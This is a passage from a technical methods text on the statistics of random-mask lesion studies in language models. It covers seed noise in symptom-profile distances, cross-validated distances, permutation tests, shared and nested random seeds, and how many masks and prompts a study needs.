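| Measure | Squared distance between components | Squared distance between seeds | Difference | Estimated true distance | Share due to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | 6.30 | 5.86 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Ten symptoms | 0.0299 | 0.0182 | 0.0117 | 0.108 | 61% |

For surface features, the estimated true distance between components is about a quarter of the distance between two masks over the same matrix.

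These estimates are fragile, especially the 0.67, which comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Changing the distance between components by about 2 percent, from 2.51 to 2.45 or 2.57, would change the estimate to 0.38 or 0.87.

The subtraction also assumes that the spread between seeds is the same for every component. The key matrix is in every comparison between components but accounts for only a quarter of the comparisons between seeds. If key masks vary less than feed-forward masks, as the answer lengths suggest, the subtraction therefore removes too much. If key masks did not vary at all, the correct deduction would be a third smaller, and the estimates would be 1.55 for surface features and 0.133 for symptoms.

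The formula also assumes that the masks are independent, but the matrices compared here shared a seed. This probably matters little for matrices of different shapes, though any resemblance between their masks would make the noise in the two equations unequal. Finally, the formula requires averages of squared distances, while Roll and colleagues report average distances. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance of the distances, so the estimates are off if one set of distances varies more than the other.

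The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the mask noise in the main result. From the symptom check, the noise in one profile is about 0.0182 / 2 = 0.0091. A stratum compares three feed-forward matrices with four attention matrices, so its difference has a noise of 0.0091 × (1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.0053. Averaging over 360 strata, of which 270 have random masks, leaves 270 × 0.0053 / 360², or about 0.000011, whose square root is 0.33 percentage points. Masks would account for less than 1 percent of the squared distance of 3.73 points. The check used fewer symptoms, a different scorer and only one model, but even ten times as much noise would account for less than a tenth of the squared distance.

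Comparisons between single conditions do not benefit from this averaging. Roll and colleagues matched 96 feed-forward lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount. The median distance between matched profiles was 28.3 points, which they take as a sign that the two kinds of damage differ even when they disturb the model equally. But this distance includes the noise in both profiles. Interpreting it would require the distance between two attention lesions matched in the same way, which could also be large.

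### Cross-validated distances

With at least two masks per matrix, a researcher can remove the noise without assuming equal spread. The method is to divide the masks of each matrix into two sets, A and B, and average the profiles within each set. The cross-validated squared distance multiplies the difference in set A by the difference in set B:

d²_cv = Σ(x_Ak − y_Ak)(x_Bk − y_Bk).

An ordinary squared distance multiplies each deviation by itself, so noise always adds to the total. Here, the noise in A is multiplied by independent noise in B, and these products average to zero.

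Take two symptoms and two masks per matrix:

| | Repetition | Off topic |
|---|---|---|
| Key, mask A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Key, mask B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gate, mask A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gate, mask B | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The difference between key and gate is (0.10, −0.20) in set A and (0.10, −0.10) in set B. The cross-validated squared distance is 0.10 × 0.10 + (−0.20) × (−0.10) = 0.03, so the distance is about 0.17.

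Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that this formula equals the average squared distance between the two conditions, using pairs from opposite sets, minus the average squared distance within each condition. In the example, that is 0.045 − 0.015 = 0.03. If the division into sets is random, pairs of different conditions from the same set can also be included, which changes the result to 0.04 − 0.015 = 0.025. In tests on brain recordings and simulated data, this version was slightly more reliable and more accurate because it averages over more pairs.

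With more than two masks, the researcher can average the squared distances over all pairs of masks from different matrices and subtract the average over pairs from the same matrix, giving both matrices equal weight. The simulations of Caplette and Lippé suggest that, for Euclidean distances, this is usually at least as accurate as dividing the masks into sets. If a study uses the same seeds for both matrices and their masks might resemble each other, it is safer to compare only masks with different seeds.

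A cross-validated squared distance can be negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) points out that the estimates fall symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero. Researchers should keep the negative values when averaging, because replacing them with zero would make the average too large again. For distances based on correlation, Caplette and Lippé warn that cross-validation cannot remove all of the bias, because noise pulls the correlations themselves towards zero.

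Cross-validation also shows whether two measurements of a difference agree on its direction, which can't be determined from their distances alone. Roll and colleagues had two language models score the same answers from key and feed-forward lesions. The distance between the lesions was similar with both sets of scores, at 9.16 points for Gemini and 9.86 for Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model. But the cosine between the two difference vectors was −0.38, so the two sets of scores tended to disagree about which symptoms were more common after which lesion. Multiplying one vector by the other, as in the formula above, therefore gives a negative result. Gemma 4 also scored the 480 answers in the third mask check, which is another reason not to treat that check as a direct test of the main result.

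### A permutation test for profiles

Even a corrected distance may be positive by chance. Anderson (2001) devised a suitable test, now known as PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance), for ecologists who wanted to know whether groups of sites differ in their mix of species. In a lesion study, each matrix is a group, and the profile from each mask is one observation.

With a groups of n masks each, and N = an masks in total, the test starts from two sums:

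SS_T = (1/N) × the sum of squared distances over all pairs of masks,

SS_W = (1/n) × the sum of squared distances over pairs of masks from the same group.

It then compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

F = [ (SS_T − SS_W) / (a − 1) ] / [ SS_W / (N − a) ].

The researcher repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates F to find out how often chance gives an F this large. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, whose F is at least as large as the original F.

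For the four profiles in the example above, SS_T is 0.0475 and SS_W is 0.015, so F = 4.3. The four masks can be divided into two pairs in only two other ways, which give F = 0.7 and F = 0.1. The true grouping has the largest F of the three, but the p-value is still 1/3.

With few masks, even a large difference cannot be significant. Two matrices with three masks each allow 10 distinct groupings, so p cannot fall below 0.1. With five masks each, there are 126 groupings and the minimum p is 0.008. In the third check, therefore, no test of the key matrix against one feed-forward matrix in one layer could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing all four matrices together allows 15,400 groupings, but a significant result would show only that at least one matrix differs from the others.

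The choice of what to shuffle also matters. In one of Anderson's examples, wooden panels of different sizes are attached to sticks on an oyster farm, two to each stick. To test the effect of panel size, she shuffled whole sticks, because panels on the same stick share its surroundings. Answers from one lesioned model also share a mask, so a test of the 480 answers should shuffle the 24 masks, within each layer. Shuffling single answers would treat the 20 answers from one mask as independent draws and make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

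The test assumes that the components' profiles would be interchangeable if the components had the same effect. This assumption fails if one component's profiles have a larger spread, as those of a down matrix with a super weight might. *DTH*, a paper on testing for differences in spread, warns that PERMANOVA alone often cannot tell whether groups differ in their averages, their spread or both. Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2017), in *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses*, report that unequal spread does little harm when all groups have the same size. When sizes differ, the test gives too many false positives if the smaller group has the larger spread, and too few if the larger group does. They propose a modified F for that case, but a lesion study can usually avoid the problem by drawing the same number of masks for every component.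 It is unclear how well this works with only three to five masks per component, since the groups in their first set of simulations had at least ten observations.

### The share of variance due to components

A small p-value does not show how much of the variation comes from components and how much from masks. The intraclass correlation does. *Intraclass correlation*, an introduction to the measure, describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a single outcome, such as accuracy,

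ICC = σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_M²),

where σ_C² is the variance between components and σ_M² is the variance between masks within a component. A value of 1 means that the mask makes no difference, and 0 means that the component makes none.

Xu, Reiss and Cribben (2019), in *Generalized reliability based on distances*, extend the measure to anything with a distance, including symptom profiles:

ICC = 1 − (mean squared distance within components) / (mean squared distance between components).

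For the mask checks, this gives about 0.07 for surface features and 0.39 for symptoms. These values are one minus the shares due to seeds (93 and 61 percent), so they depend on the same assumptions. They also cover only contrasts with the key matrix, whereas a full calculation would include every pair of matrices. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* uses a scale that rates reliability as poor below 0.5 and good from 0.75. Both values are poor on this scale, but they apply to profiles from a single mask. Averaging three masks would raise the symptom value from 0.39 to about 0.66.

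An intraclass correlation also depends on which components a study includes. The MRI paper notes that researchers can raise it by choosing participants who differ more in age, without measuring anyone more accurately. Similarly, adding a matrix whose ablation destroys the model would raise the correlation without making the masks less noisy. Studies should therefore report the spread between seeds as well as the correlation.

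With few components, the estimate is uncertain and tends to be too low. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, this bias was noticeable with 10 individuals and true values of 0.2 and 0.5, even with four measurements per individual. A lesion study of seven matrices has only seven groups.

### Small spread at a floor

A small spread between seeds normally suggests that the choice of mask hardly matters, but symptom rates also vary little between masks when the lesion is too weak to have an effect or the measure is too coarse to detect one. Accuracy likewise varies little near its floor or ceiling.

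Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they lesioned single layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If no mask produces symptoms, the distances between seeds and between components are both zero, so the ratio and the intraclass correlation are undefined. Such a result can't be used to estimate how much masks would differ once the damage had an effect. When Roll and colleagues lesioned several layers at once at a severity of 0.25, the model repeated itself in 41 percent of answers after gate lesions and 2 percent after key lesions. Repeated draws of lesions like these would show how much the mask matters in this larger model.

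The same problem can affect part of a study. In the smaller models, lesions beyond about 70 percent of the network's depth had almost no effect on symptoms. Different masks in those layers would give similar results, so including them in an average would understate the spread in earlier layers, where lesions do more damage.

A coarse measure can also hide differences between masks when its value is well above the floor. In the small check with eight prompts, the rate of very short answers after key lesions was 0.375 ± 0.000 over five masks, so three of the eight answers were very short with every mask. The rate could change only in steps of 0.125, so smaller differences between masks could not appear. The same masks did differ in repetition, which had a mean of 0.136 and a standard deviation of 0.028.

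Researchers should check that the lesions changed the results at all, relative to the intact model, before treating a small spread between seeds as a sign of stability. If the results did not change, researchers can try a stronger lesion or a finer measure, such as the change in next-token probabilities.

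## Averaging over masks and sharing seeds between conditions

A researcher who uses random lesions can fix one mask seed and report that result, or draw several masks and average over them. The average estimates

μ_c = E[ x(c, M) ],

where x(c, M) is the result in condition c with mask M, and E is the expected value over every mask the random generator could produce. Roll and colleagues call this seed marginalization. With n masks, the estimate is simply the mean of the n results. A fixed seed gives x(c, M) for a single mask.

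### Fixing a seed or averaging

A fixed seed gives an exactly repeatable result, but only about one damaged network. A claim about the component needs the average.

A seed also does not guarantee exact repetition. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) notes that TensorFlow, a common software library, has produced different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) reports that results changed with the processor model and the software version. Saving the mask itself is therefore safer than saving only its seed.

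The case for a fixed seed is that it provides control and reduces work, the two reasons Roll and colleagues give. Using five masks per partial lesion in their study would have roughly quadrupled the number of answers to generate and score.

Sharing a seed between conditions controls for the mask only if both conditions end up with corresponding masks, and even then the result describes only that mask. A single seed also gives no estimate of the spread between seeds, so the researcher cannot tell how misleading the result might be. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image network with 10,000 training seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points, but it ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent. Accuracy can vary far more between random masks over a matrix with one critical weight.

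The argument about compute is stronger, but some averaging takes no extra runs. Researchers can use a new seed in every condition instead of reusing the old one, so that a comparison across many conditions averages over many masks. Within one condition, they can test four masks on five different prompts each instead of one mask on all 20, which still produces 20 answers. However, differences between the four masks then also reflect differences between their prompts.

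### Sharing prompts and seeds

When a study compares two conditions, they can share some of their random draws. If X and Y are the two results, then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y).

Sharing changes neither the average results nor their separate variances, only the covariance. Simulation researchers call the method common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain that it works when both systems respond to the same random inputs in similar ways. If X and Y each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between them varies as follows:

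| Correlation between X and Y | Variance of X − Y | Standard deviation of X − Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 32 | 5.7 |
| −0.3 | 41.6 | 6.4 |

Sharing prompts between conditions usually helps, because a prompt that is hard for one damaged network tends to be hard for another. It also keeps differences between test sets from being mistaken for differences between conditions. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared three seeds of a method for improving a model with its own majority-vote answers. The first seed had a larger test set than the others, so the paper recalculated its result on the same 175 problems. The ratio of problems lost to problems gained was 0.55 for that seed and 1.53 and 1.33 for the other two. With the problems held fixed, changing the seed turned an apparent net gain into a net loss.

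Sharing seeds between conditions can help just as much if each seed controls the same random processes in both. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used 22 seeds to simulate an economy with and without a universal basic income. Outcomes from the two conditions, paired by seed, had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the 95 percent interval for the estimated change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used differences within seeds, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated the runs as independent. Sharma expects little gain when the systems use their seeds for different random processes.

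Key and gate matrices are such a case. In the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B-IT, the key matrices have 3.8 million weights and the gate matrices 103.5 million. The same seed may start both masks with the same random numbers, but those numbers apply to weights that have nothing to do with each other. Whether a shared seed helps therefore depends on the pair of conditions:

| Conditions compared | What a shared mask seed does |
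|---|---|
| One matrix at two severities | Can make the lighter lesion part of the heavier one |
| One matrix in a base model and its instruction-tuned version | Removes corresponding weights, so it should help |
| Gate and up matrices in one layer, removing whole units | Disables the same units |
| Key and gate matrices | Gives unrelated lesions |
| The same unit numbers in two layers or two separately trained networks | Usually gives unrelated lesions, despite equal shapes |

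The gate and up lesions are equivalent. A unit's signal is the product of its gate and up outputs, so it is zero whichever one the mask removes, provided the activation function maps zero to zero, as the usual ones do. Accordingly, when Roll and colleagues removed either all the gate matrices or all the up matrices in those 13 layers, the two lesions gave identical scores on all four measures they reported.

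Programs can also lose the benefit of sharing seeds by accident. If one generator supplies both the mask and the text sampling, a larger mask uses more random numbers, so sampling starts at a different point in the sequence. Separate generators for masks, prompts and sampling avoid this. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* found that separate streams for each random input usually, but not always, reduced variance the most. In its inventory simulation, however, common random numbers produced a negative correlation and increased the variance.

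The analysis has to account for the shared seeds, either by calculating a difference for each seed or by using a regression with correlated errors, as *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* proposes. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt because it does no harm, but with very few seeds it can widen the confidence interval. With three seeds per condition, a 95 percent interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean difference in a paired analysis and 2.78 in an unpaired one, so pairing makes the interval about 55 percent wider if the correlation is zero.

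### Nested masks across severities

A study of how damage grows with severity can use nested masks:

1. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 for every weight, and save these numbers.
2. At severity s, remove every weight whose number is below s.
3. Use the same numbers at every severity, then repeat the procedure with new numbers for the next draw.

Each mask still removes every weight with probability s, but the lesion at 0.5 now includes everything in the lesion at 0.25. In the additive model, where each unit i has a fixed cost w_i, the difference between severities s and t (with t larger) comes only from the extra units, so its variance is

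(t − s)(1 − t + s) Σw_i².

When the masks share seeds, the variance of the difference in damage between removal fractions of 0.25 and 0.5 is 0.19 Σw_i², compared with 0.44 Σw_i² for independent masks. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the reduction is smaller, from 0.375 Σw_i² to 0.25 Σw_i². If removing more weights never reduces the damage, a theorem by Glasserman and Yao implies that no other way of linking the masks weight by weight gives a higher covariance.

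Nested masks would also make damage curves easier to interpret. A heavier lesion sometimes did less harm in the networks of Lusch and colleagues, possibly because it used a new mask. If the masks were nested, so that the heavier lesion removed the same weights as the lighter one plus some more, such a reversal would mean that removing the extra weights helped.

Nested masks make an average across severities less precise, and they do not make the average at any one severity more precise. In the additive model, the mean damage over severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 has twice the variance with nested masks as with independent ones. A study that pools severities, as Roll and colleagues do for their main result, should therefore use independent masks.

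### Masks balanced across layers or blocks

An ordinary random mask may take many units from one layer and few from another. To balance it:

1. Divide the units into blocks, such as layers or groups of heads.
2. Remove the same fraction s of each block, choosing at random within the block.
3. Make a new random choice in every block for each draw.

This is a form of stratified sampling. It removes the variation that comes from differences between blocks and leaves the variation within them. Suppose a network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a lesion removes 36 of the 144 heads. If removing a head does 1 point of damage in three of the layers and none in the others, the mean damage is 9 points. Choosing the 36 heads at random from the whole network gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Choosing three at random from each layer reduces the standard deviation to zero, because every mask then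 removes exactly nine heads from those three layers.

If each layer instead has three important heads, balancing slightly increases the standard deviation, from 2.26 to 2.35 points. The textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* says the largest gains come from exploiting specific features of a problem. For balanced masks, that means choosing blocks that differ in importance.

Balancing also changes which lesions are possible. No balanced mask in this example can remove a whole layer, though an ordinary one could. If the network collapses only when it loses most of a layer, balanced masks would miss that damage, and their average would estimate a different quantity from the average over ordinary masks.

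### Complementary pairs

A complementary pair uses one set of random numbers for two masks:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 for every weight.
2. In one mask, remove the weights with numbers below s.
3. In the other, remove the weights with numbers above 1 − s.
4. Average the two results and treat the pair as one draw.

At s = 0.5, each mask removes exactly the weights the other keeps. In the additive model, the two results always add up to the effect of removing all the weights, so their average has no variance. At 0.25 or 0.75, the two results have a correlation of −1/3, and the variance of their average is a third lower than with independent masks. At 0.25, averaging over four masks that each remove a different quarter of the weights would eliminate the variance.

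Lecture notes also titled *Variance Reduction Techniques* give the general condition for functions of one random number: if the function only rises or only falls, a mirrored pair never has more variance than two independent draws. The same is true of whole masks if removing more weights never reduces the damage. Here are three cases with two units and s = 0.5:

| How the two units work | Correlation within a pair | Variance of the pair's average, relative to two independent masks |
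|---|---|---|
| Independently, with half the work each | −1 | 0 |
| As backups, so that either is sufficient | −1/3 | 67% |
| In opposition, so that losing only one does damage | +1 | 200% |

In the last case, a mask that removes only one unit has a complement that removes only the other. Both do the same damage, so the second mask adds no information. This could matter in networks where excitation and inhibition balance each other.

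*Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* found that combining complementary pairs with shared seeds creates unwanted negative correlations between the two systems being compared. Neither method alone nor the combination was always best, so the paper proposes using pilot runs to choose among them.

### Shared errors that do not average out

The positive correlation that makes a difference more precise makes an average less precise. If k results each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

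σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

With σ² = 1, this gives:

| Number of results, k | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.3 |

When results have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten of them are worth fewer than three independent results, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. The usual standard error is too small here because it is calculated from the differences between results, and an error common to all of them does not make them differ. For these ten results, it would typically be about 0.26, while the true standard error is 0.61.

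Reusing a mask seed has this effect when the masks correspond, such as across severities or related models. Testing one damaged network on ten tasks has the same effect. A good compromise is to share a seed within each comparison and change it between comparisons. For example, a study of a base model and its tuned version could use the same mask for both models in layer 1, then a new mask for both in layer 2.

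Bouthillier and colleagues used an equivalent formula to explain why researchers should vary many sources of randomness at once. They compared repeating the whole training process, including the hyperparameter search, with a faster method that searched once and reused the settings. When they varied only the initial weights, even 100 runs of the faster method were at best as precise as two full repetitions. When they varied everything except the search, the faster runs matched between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred of the faster runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the full method. The equivalent in a lesion study is to vary masks, prompts and replacement values together when estimating an average.

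Varying everything together does not show which source caused the spread. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* later addressed this problem by dividing the total variance among sources of noise. It also calculates a reliability coefficient, much like the intraclass correlation for components and masks.

Bethard reviewed how 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 used training seeds. Of these, 37 used them in ways that Bethard considers safe: choosing the best model, combining several models, or measuring sensitivity to the seed. The other 48 used them in risky ways. Half of those fixed a single seed, and half compared systems by varying only the seed. The search covered only papers that mentioned a random seed, so it probably missed many that used one fixed seed without saying so.

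Bethard recommends tuning the training seed like any other setting, while Bouthillier and colleagues average over it. They differ partly because Bethard is often concerned with the best model a method can produce, and Bouthillier and colleagues with a method's typical performance. The case for averaging is stronger for mask seeds, because a claim about what a component does concerns the typical effect of damaging it.

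## How many draws an average or a difference needs

The number of masks a study needs depends on the between-seed spread σ and on the size of the effect it has to measure. The standard error of an average over n independent masks is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many masks. When σ is known, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. Estimating an average to within ±h therefore takes

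n = (1.96σ/h)²

masks. If σ is 4 points of accuracy, 16 masks give the average to within 2 points, and 62 give it to within 1 point.

### Detecting a difference between two components

Suppose that two components have the same spread σ and that their true average effects differ by δ. With n independent masks for each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). A test at the 5 percent level reports a difference when the measured one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference varies around δ, so it passes this threshold 80 percent of the time only if δ lies another 0.84 standard errors above it. This gives

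δ = (1.96 + 0.84) √(2σ²/n),

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)² masks per component.

The 80 percent is the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4 points, detecting a true difference of 4 points takes 16 masks per component, 2 points takes 64, and 1 point takes 256. The formula gives too low a number when few masks are needed, because the study must then estimate σ from those few masks. For a difference of 8 points, it gives four masks per component, but a t-test needs six.

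If the spreads differ, 2σ² becomes σ₁² + σ₂². In the small mask check by Roll and colleagues, the standard deviation in answer length was 2.79 for gate masks and 0.74 for key masks. With these spreads, detecting a difference of 2 in average length would take about 17 masks for each matrix. Drawing masks in proportion to the spreads would give the same power with 26 masks (20 gate and 6 key) instead of 34. They measured a difference of 0.43, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 350 masks per matrix.

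Researchers in reinforcement learning, where networks learn from rewards, met this problem earlier with training seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.0016. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also found a "significant" difference (p = 0.031) between two groups of five runs from one algorithm, then worked out how many seeds such comparisons need.

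Using few seeds can also make real differences easy to miss. When Colas and colleagues compared two versions of the algorithm with five seeds each, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). They calculated a 51 percent chance of missing a difference as large as the one they had measured. With ten seeds each, that chance fell to 19 percent, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

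*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, reports results with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across training seeds. By the same formula, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

All these formulas need σ, and a few draws determine it poorly. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for σ runs from

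s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅),

where s is the standard deviation of the n results and the χ² values are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The required number of draws depends on σ², so its uncertainty is the square of this range:

| Draws | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for σ | Required draws, relative to the pilot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
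| 3 | ± 2.48 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s | 0.27 to 40 times |
| 5 | ± 1.24 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | ± 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | ± 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s | 0.58 to 2.1 times |

Three masks can show that the spread is not zero, but they are too few for a power calculation. A pilot also tends to underestimate σ. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a study needs 17 seeds per algorithm, but a five-seed pilot that underestimates σ by 40 percent, which is within the normal range of error, would give an estimate of seven. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the study than the calculation gives.

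Running twenty masks for every component may take too much compute, but components with similar spreads can be pooled to estimate a common σ. Three masks for each of four matrices in two layers give 16 degrees of freedom in total, which narrows the interval for σ to between 0.74 and 1.5 times the estimate. The gate and key matrices have different spreads, so a pooled estimate would be too small for one and too large for the other.

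More prompts do not make up for too few random masks, because each mask affects every prompt at once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that when a model's answers vary independently from question to question, the variation within each question gives a much better estimate of the noise than the variation between total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the within-question estimate. But the within-question estimate requires separate randomness for each question, which a shared mask does not provide.

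### Draws implied by the two mask-seed ratios

The ratios that Roll and colleagues measured, 1.04 for surface features and 1.27 for scored symptoms, imply a number of masks. Let B be the distance between components and W the distance between seeds, so that the true squared distance is about B² − W² if all components have the same spread. Averaging n masks per component reduces the noise in the squared distance from W² to W²/n. The noise distance, W/√n, is therefore half the true distance when

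n = 4W² / (B² − W²).

This gives 53 masks per component for surface features (49 if calculated from the rounded ratio of 1.04 instead of the distances) and 7 for the ten symptoms. Even with this many masks, the noise would make the measured distance about 12 percent too long.

The same numbers follow from the reliability of an average. If ICC is the intraclass correlation for a single mask, then an average over n masks has a reliability of

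R = n·ICC / (1 + (n − 1)·ICC),

and reaching a chosen reliability takes

n = R(1 − ICC) / (ICC(1 − R)).

At a reliability of R = 0.8, real differences contribute four times as much variance as noise, so the noise distance is half the true distance. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take 14 masks with the earlier correlation of about 0.07 and 2 masks with that of about 0.39, while a reliability of 0.9 would take about 119 and 14 masks, respectively.

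These numbers are illustrations, not recommendations, because they depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Surface features | Ten symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Distances as measured, equal spread | 53 | 7 |
| Distance between components 2% smaller | 121 | 7 |
| Distance between components 2% larger | 34 | 6 |
| Distances as measured, but key masks have no spread | 7 | 3 |

The last row is an extreme case, and 53 is probably too high, because key masks varied less than feed-forward masks in the checks. Individual contrasts also differ widely from the averages. By the same formula, two masks would be enough for the key and down matrices in layer 10, while the four weakest symptom contrasts would need about 33. These numbers come from one small model at one severity, and they would change with a different prompt set, symptom list or scorer.

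A study does not always need to reduce the noise this much. If it averages cross-validated distances over many layers, it can use a few masks per layer.

### Dividing a budget between masks and prompts

With a fixed number of answers to generate, more masks mean fewer prompts for each. If every mask meets every prompt, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_mask/n_m + σ²_prompt/n_p + σ²_rest/(n_m·n_p),

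where n_m is the number of masks and n_p the number of prompts. The last term covers prompts that are harder under some masks than others, as well as any randomness in a single answer. Take variance components of 4, 1 and 10, and a budget of 100 answers:

| Design | Masks | Prompts | Rest | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mask, 100 prompts | 4 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.11 |
| 10 masks, 10 prompts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
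| 20 masks, 5 prompts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 100 masks, 1 prompt | 0.04 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.14 |

The rest is by far the largest variance component, but all four designs average it over 100 answers and so reduce it equally. They differ only in how they balance the mask and prompt components. The best ratio of masks to prompts is σ²_mask/σ²_prompt, here 4 to 1, but moderate departures from it add little variance.

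Giving each mask its own prompts lowers the variance further. With 100 masks and one new prompt for each, the variance is (4 + 1 + 10)/100 = 0.15. Comparisons between network components can still share prompts if mask 1 of every component gets the first prompt, mask 2 the second, and so on. However, this design cannot separate the three variance components, so the pilot should test every mask on every prompt. If a study's claim covers only the prompts it used, the prompt term disappears and the case for more masks becomes stronger.

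Benchmarks that use a language model as a judge have the same structure, with judges in place of masks. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores and found that adding questions could not compensate for having only one judge. Judges disagree about which systems are better, and the variance from this disagreement is divided by the number of judges, not by the number of questions. On the MT-Bench benchmark, a single current judge scoring one answer at a time could not reach a reliability above 0.798 with any number of questions, while five judges reached 0.8 with 30 questions. The limit also depended on the format, and was 0.986 in a smaller experiment that asked judges which of two answers was better. Similarly, a lesion study may gain more from using an outcome that varies less between masks than from adding masks.

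Confidence intervals that ignore a source of error such as the choice of judge become more misleading as the number of questions grows, because the intervals shrink while that error does not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in applications to safety and political ideology. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the main source of variance before spending the budget. On a safety benchmark, the main source was the choice of judge. Using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with no judge, differences between questions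 contributed about 80 percent of the variance, so the pilot results favored adding questions first.

Seeds can also add less uncertainty than the choice of test images. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared image networks with human brain scans. (Leutenegger no longer considers the result in the title, which concerns one brain area, robust.) In another area, which processes objects, each kind of network's score had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 across five training seeds. The difference between untrained and conventionally trained networks was −0.005. Its 95 percent interval from resampling the images was −0.014 to 0.004, and more seeds would hardly have narrowed it.

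### Generalizability theory and "Memory or a Clock?"

Generalizability theory extends this calculation to any number of sources of variance. It comes from educational testing, where a score depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. A G-study (generalizability study) crosses the sources in a pilot and estimates a variance for each source and for their interactions. A D-study (decision study) uses these estimates in a formula like the one above to predict how precise other designs would be.

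*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method on simulated language-model ratings of learners' English. Repeating one prompt and model gave almost the same scores each time, with an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94. But a single score had a reliability of only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Five repetitions raised this to 0.78, while four scores from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. The simulation also shows that a pilot with few levels of a factor estimates that factor's variance imprecisely. With three models, the interval for the variance between models ran from 0.02 to 4.1.

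*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies the theory to a reinforcement-learning experiment. Each draw is a training seed, so it produces a newly trained network rather than a new lesion of the same one. The networks controlled an agent that saw only the squares in front of it and had 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a small grid. The experiment used two types of network, an LSTM, which carries information from step to step, and an MLP, which has no memory.

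Reveron-Fonseca trained both types with the same 30 seeds and tested all 60 networks on the same 64 maps. Because the agent chooses its actions partly at random, each network then repeated the test three times with its weights fixed. The model for the result of seed s on map m in repetition r is

y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr,

where μ is the overall average, a_s the effect of the seed, b_m the difficulty of the map, (ab)_sm the extra difficulty of that map for that seed, and e_smr the evaluation noise.

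For the MLP, the variances were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for noise. Noise is the largest source of variance in a single attempt, but each score averages over 64 maps. All networks are scored on the same maps, so the map term does not make their scores differ. The variance of scores across seeds is 0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64, or about 0.0055, of which 37 percent is noise. Noise made up 16 percent of the variance for the LSTM and 25 percent for the difference between the MLP and the LSTM.

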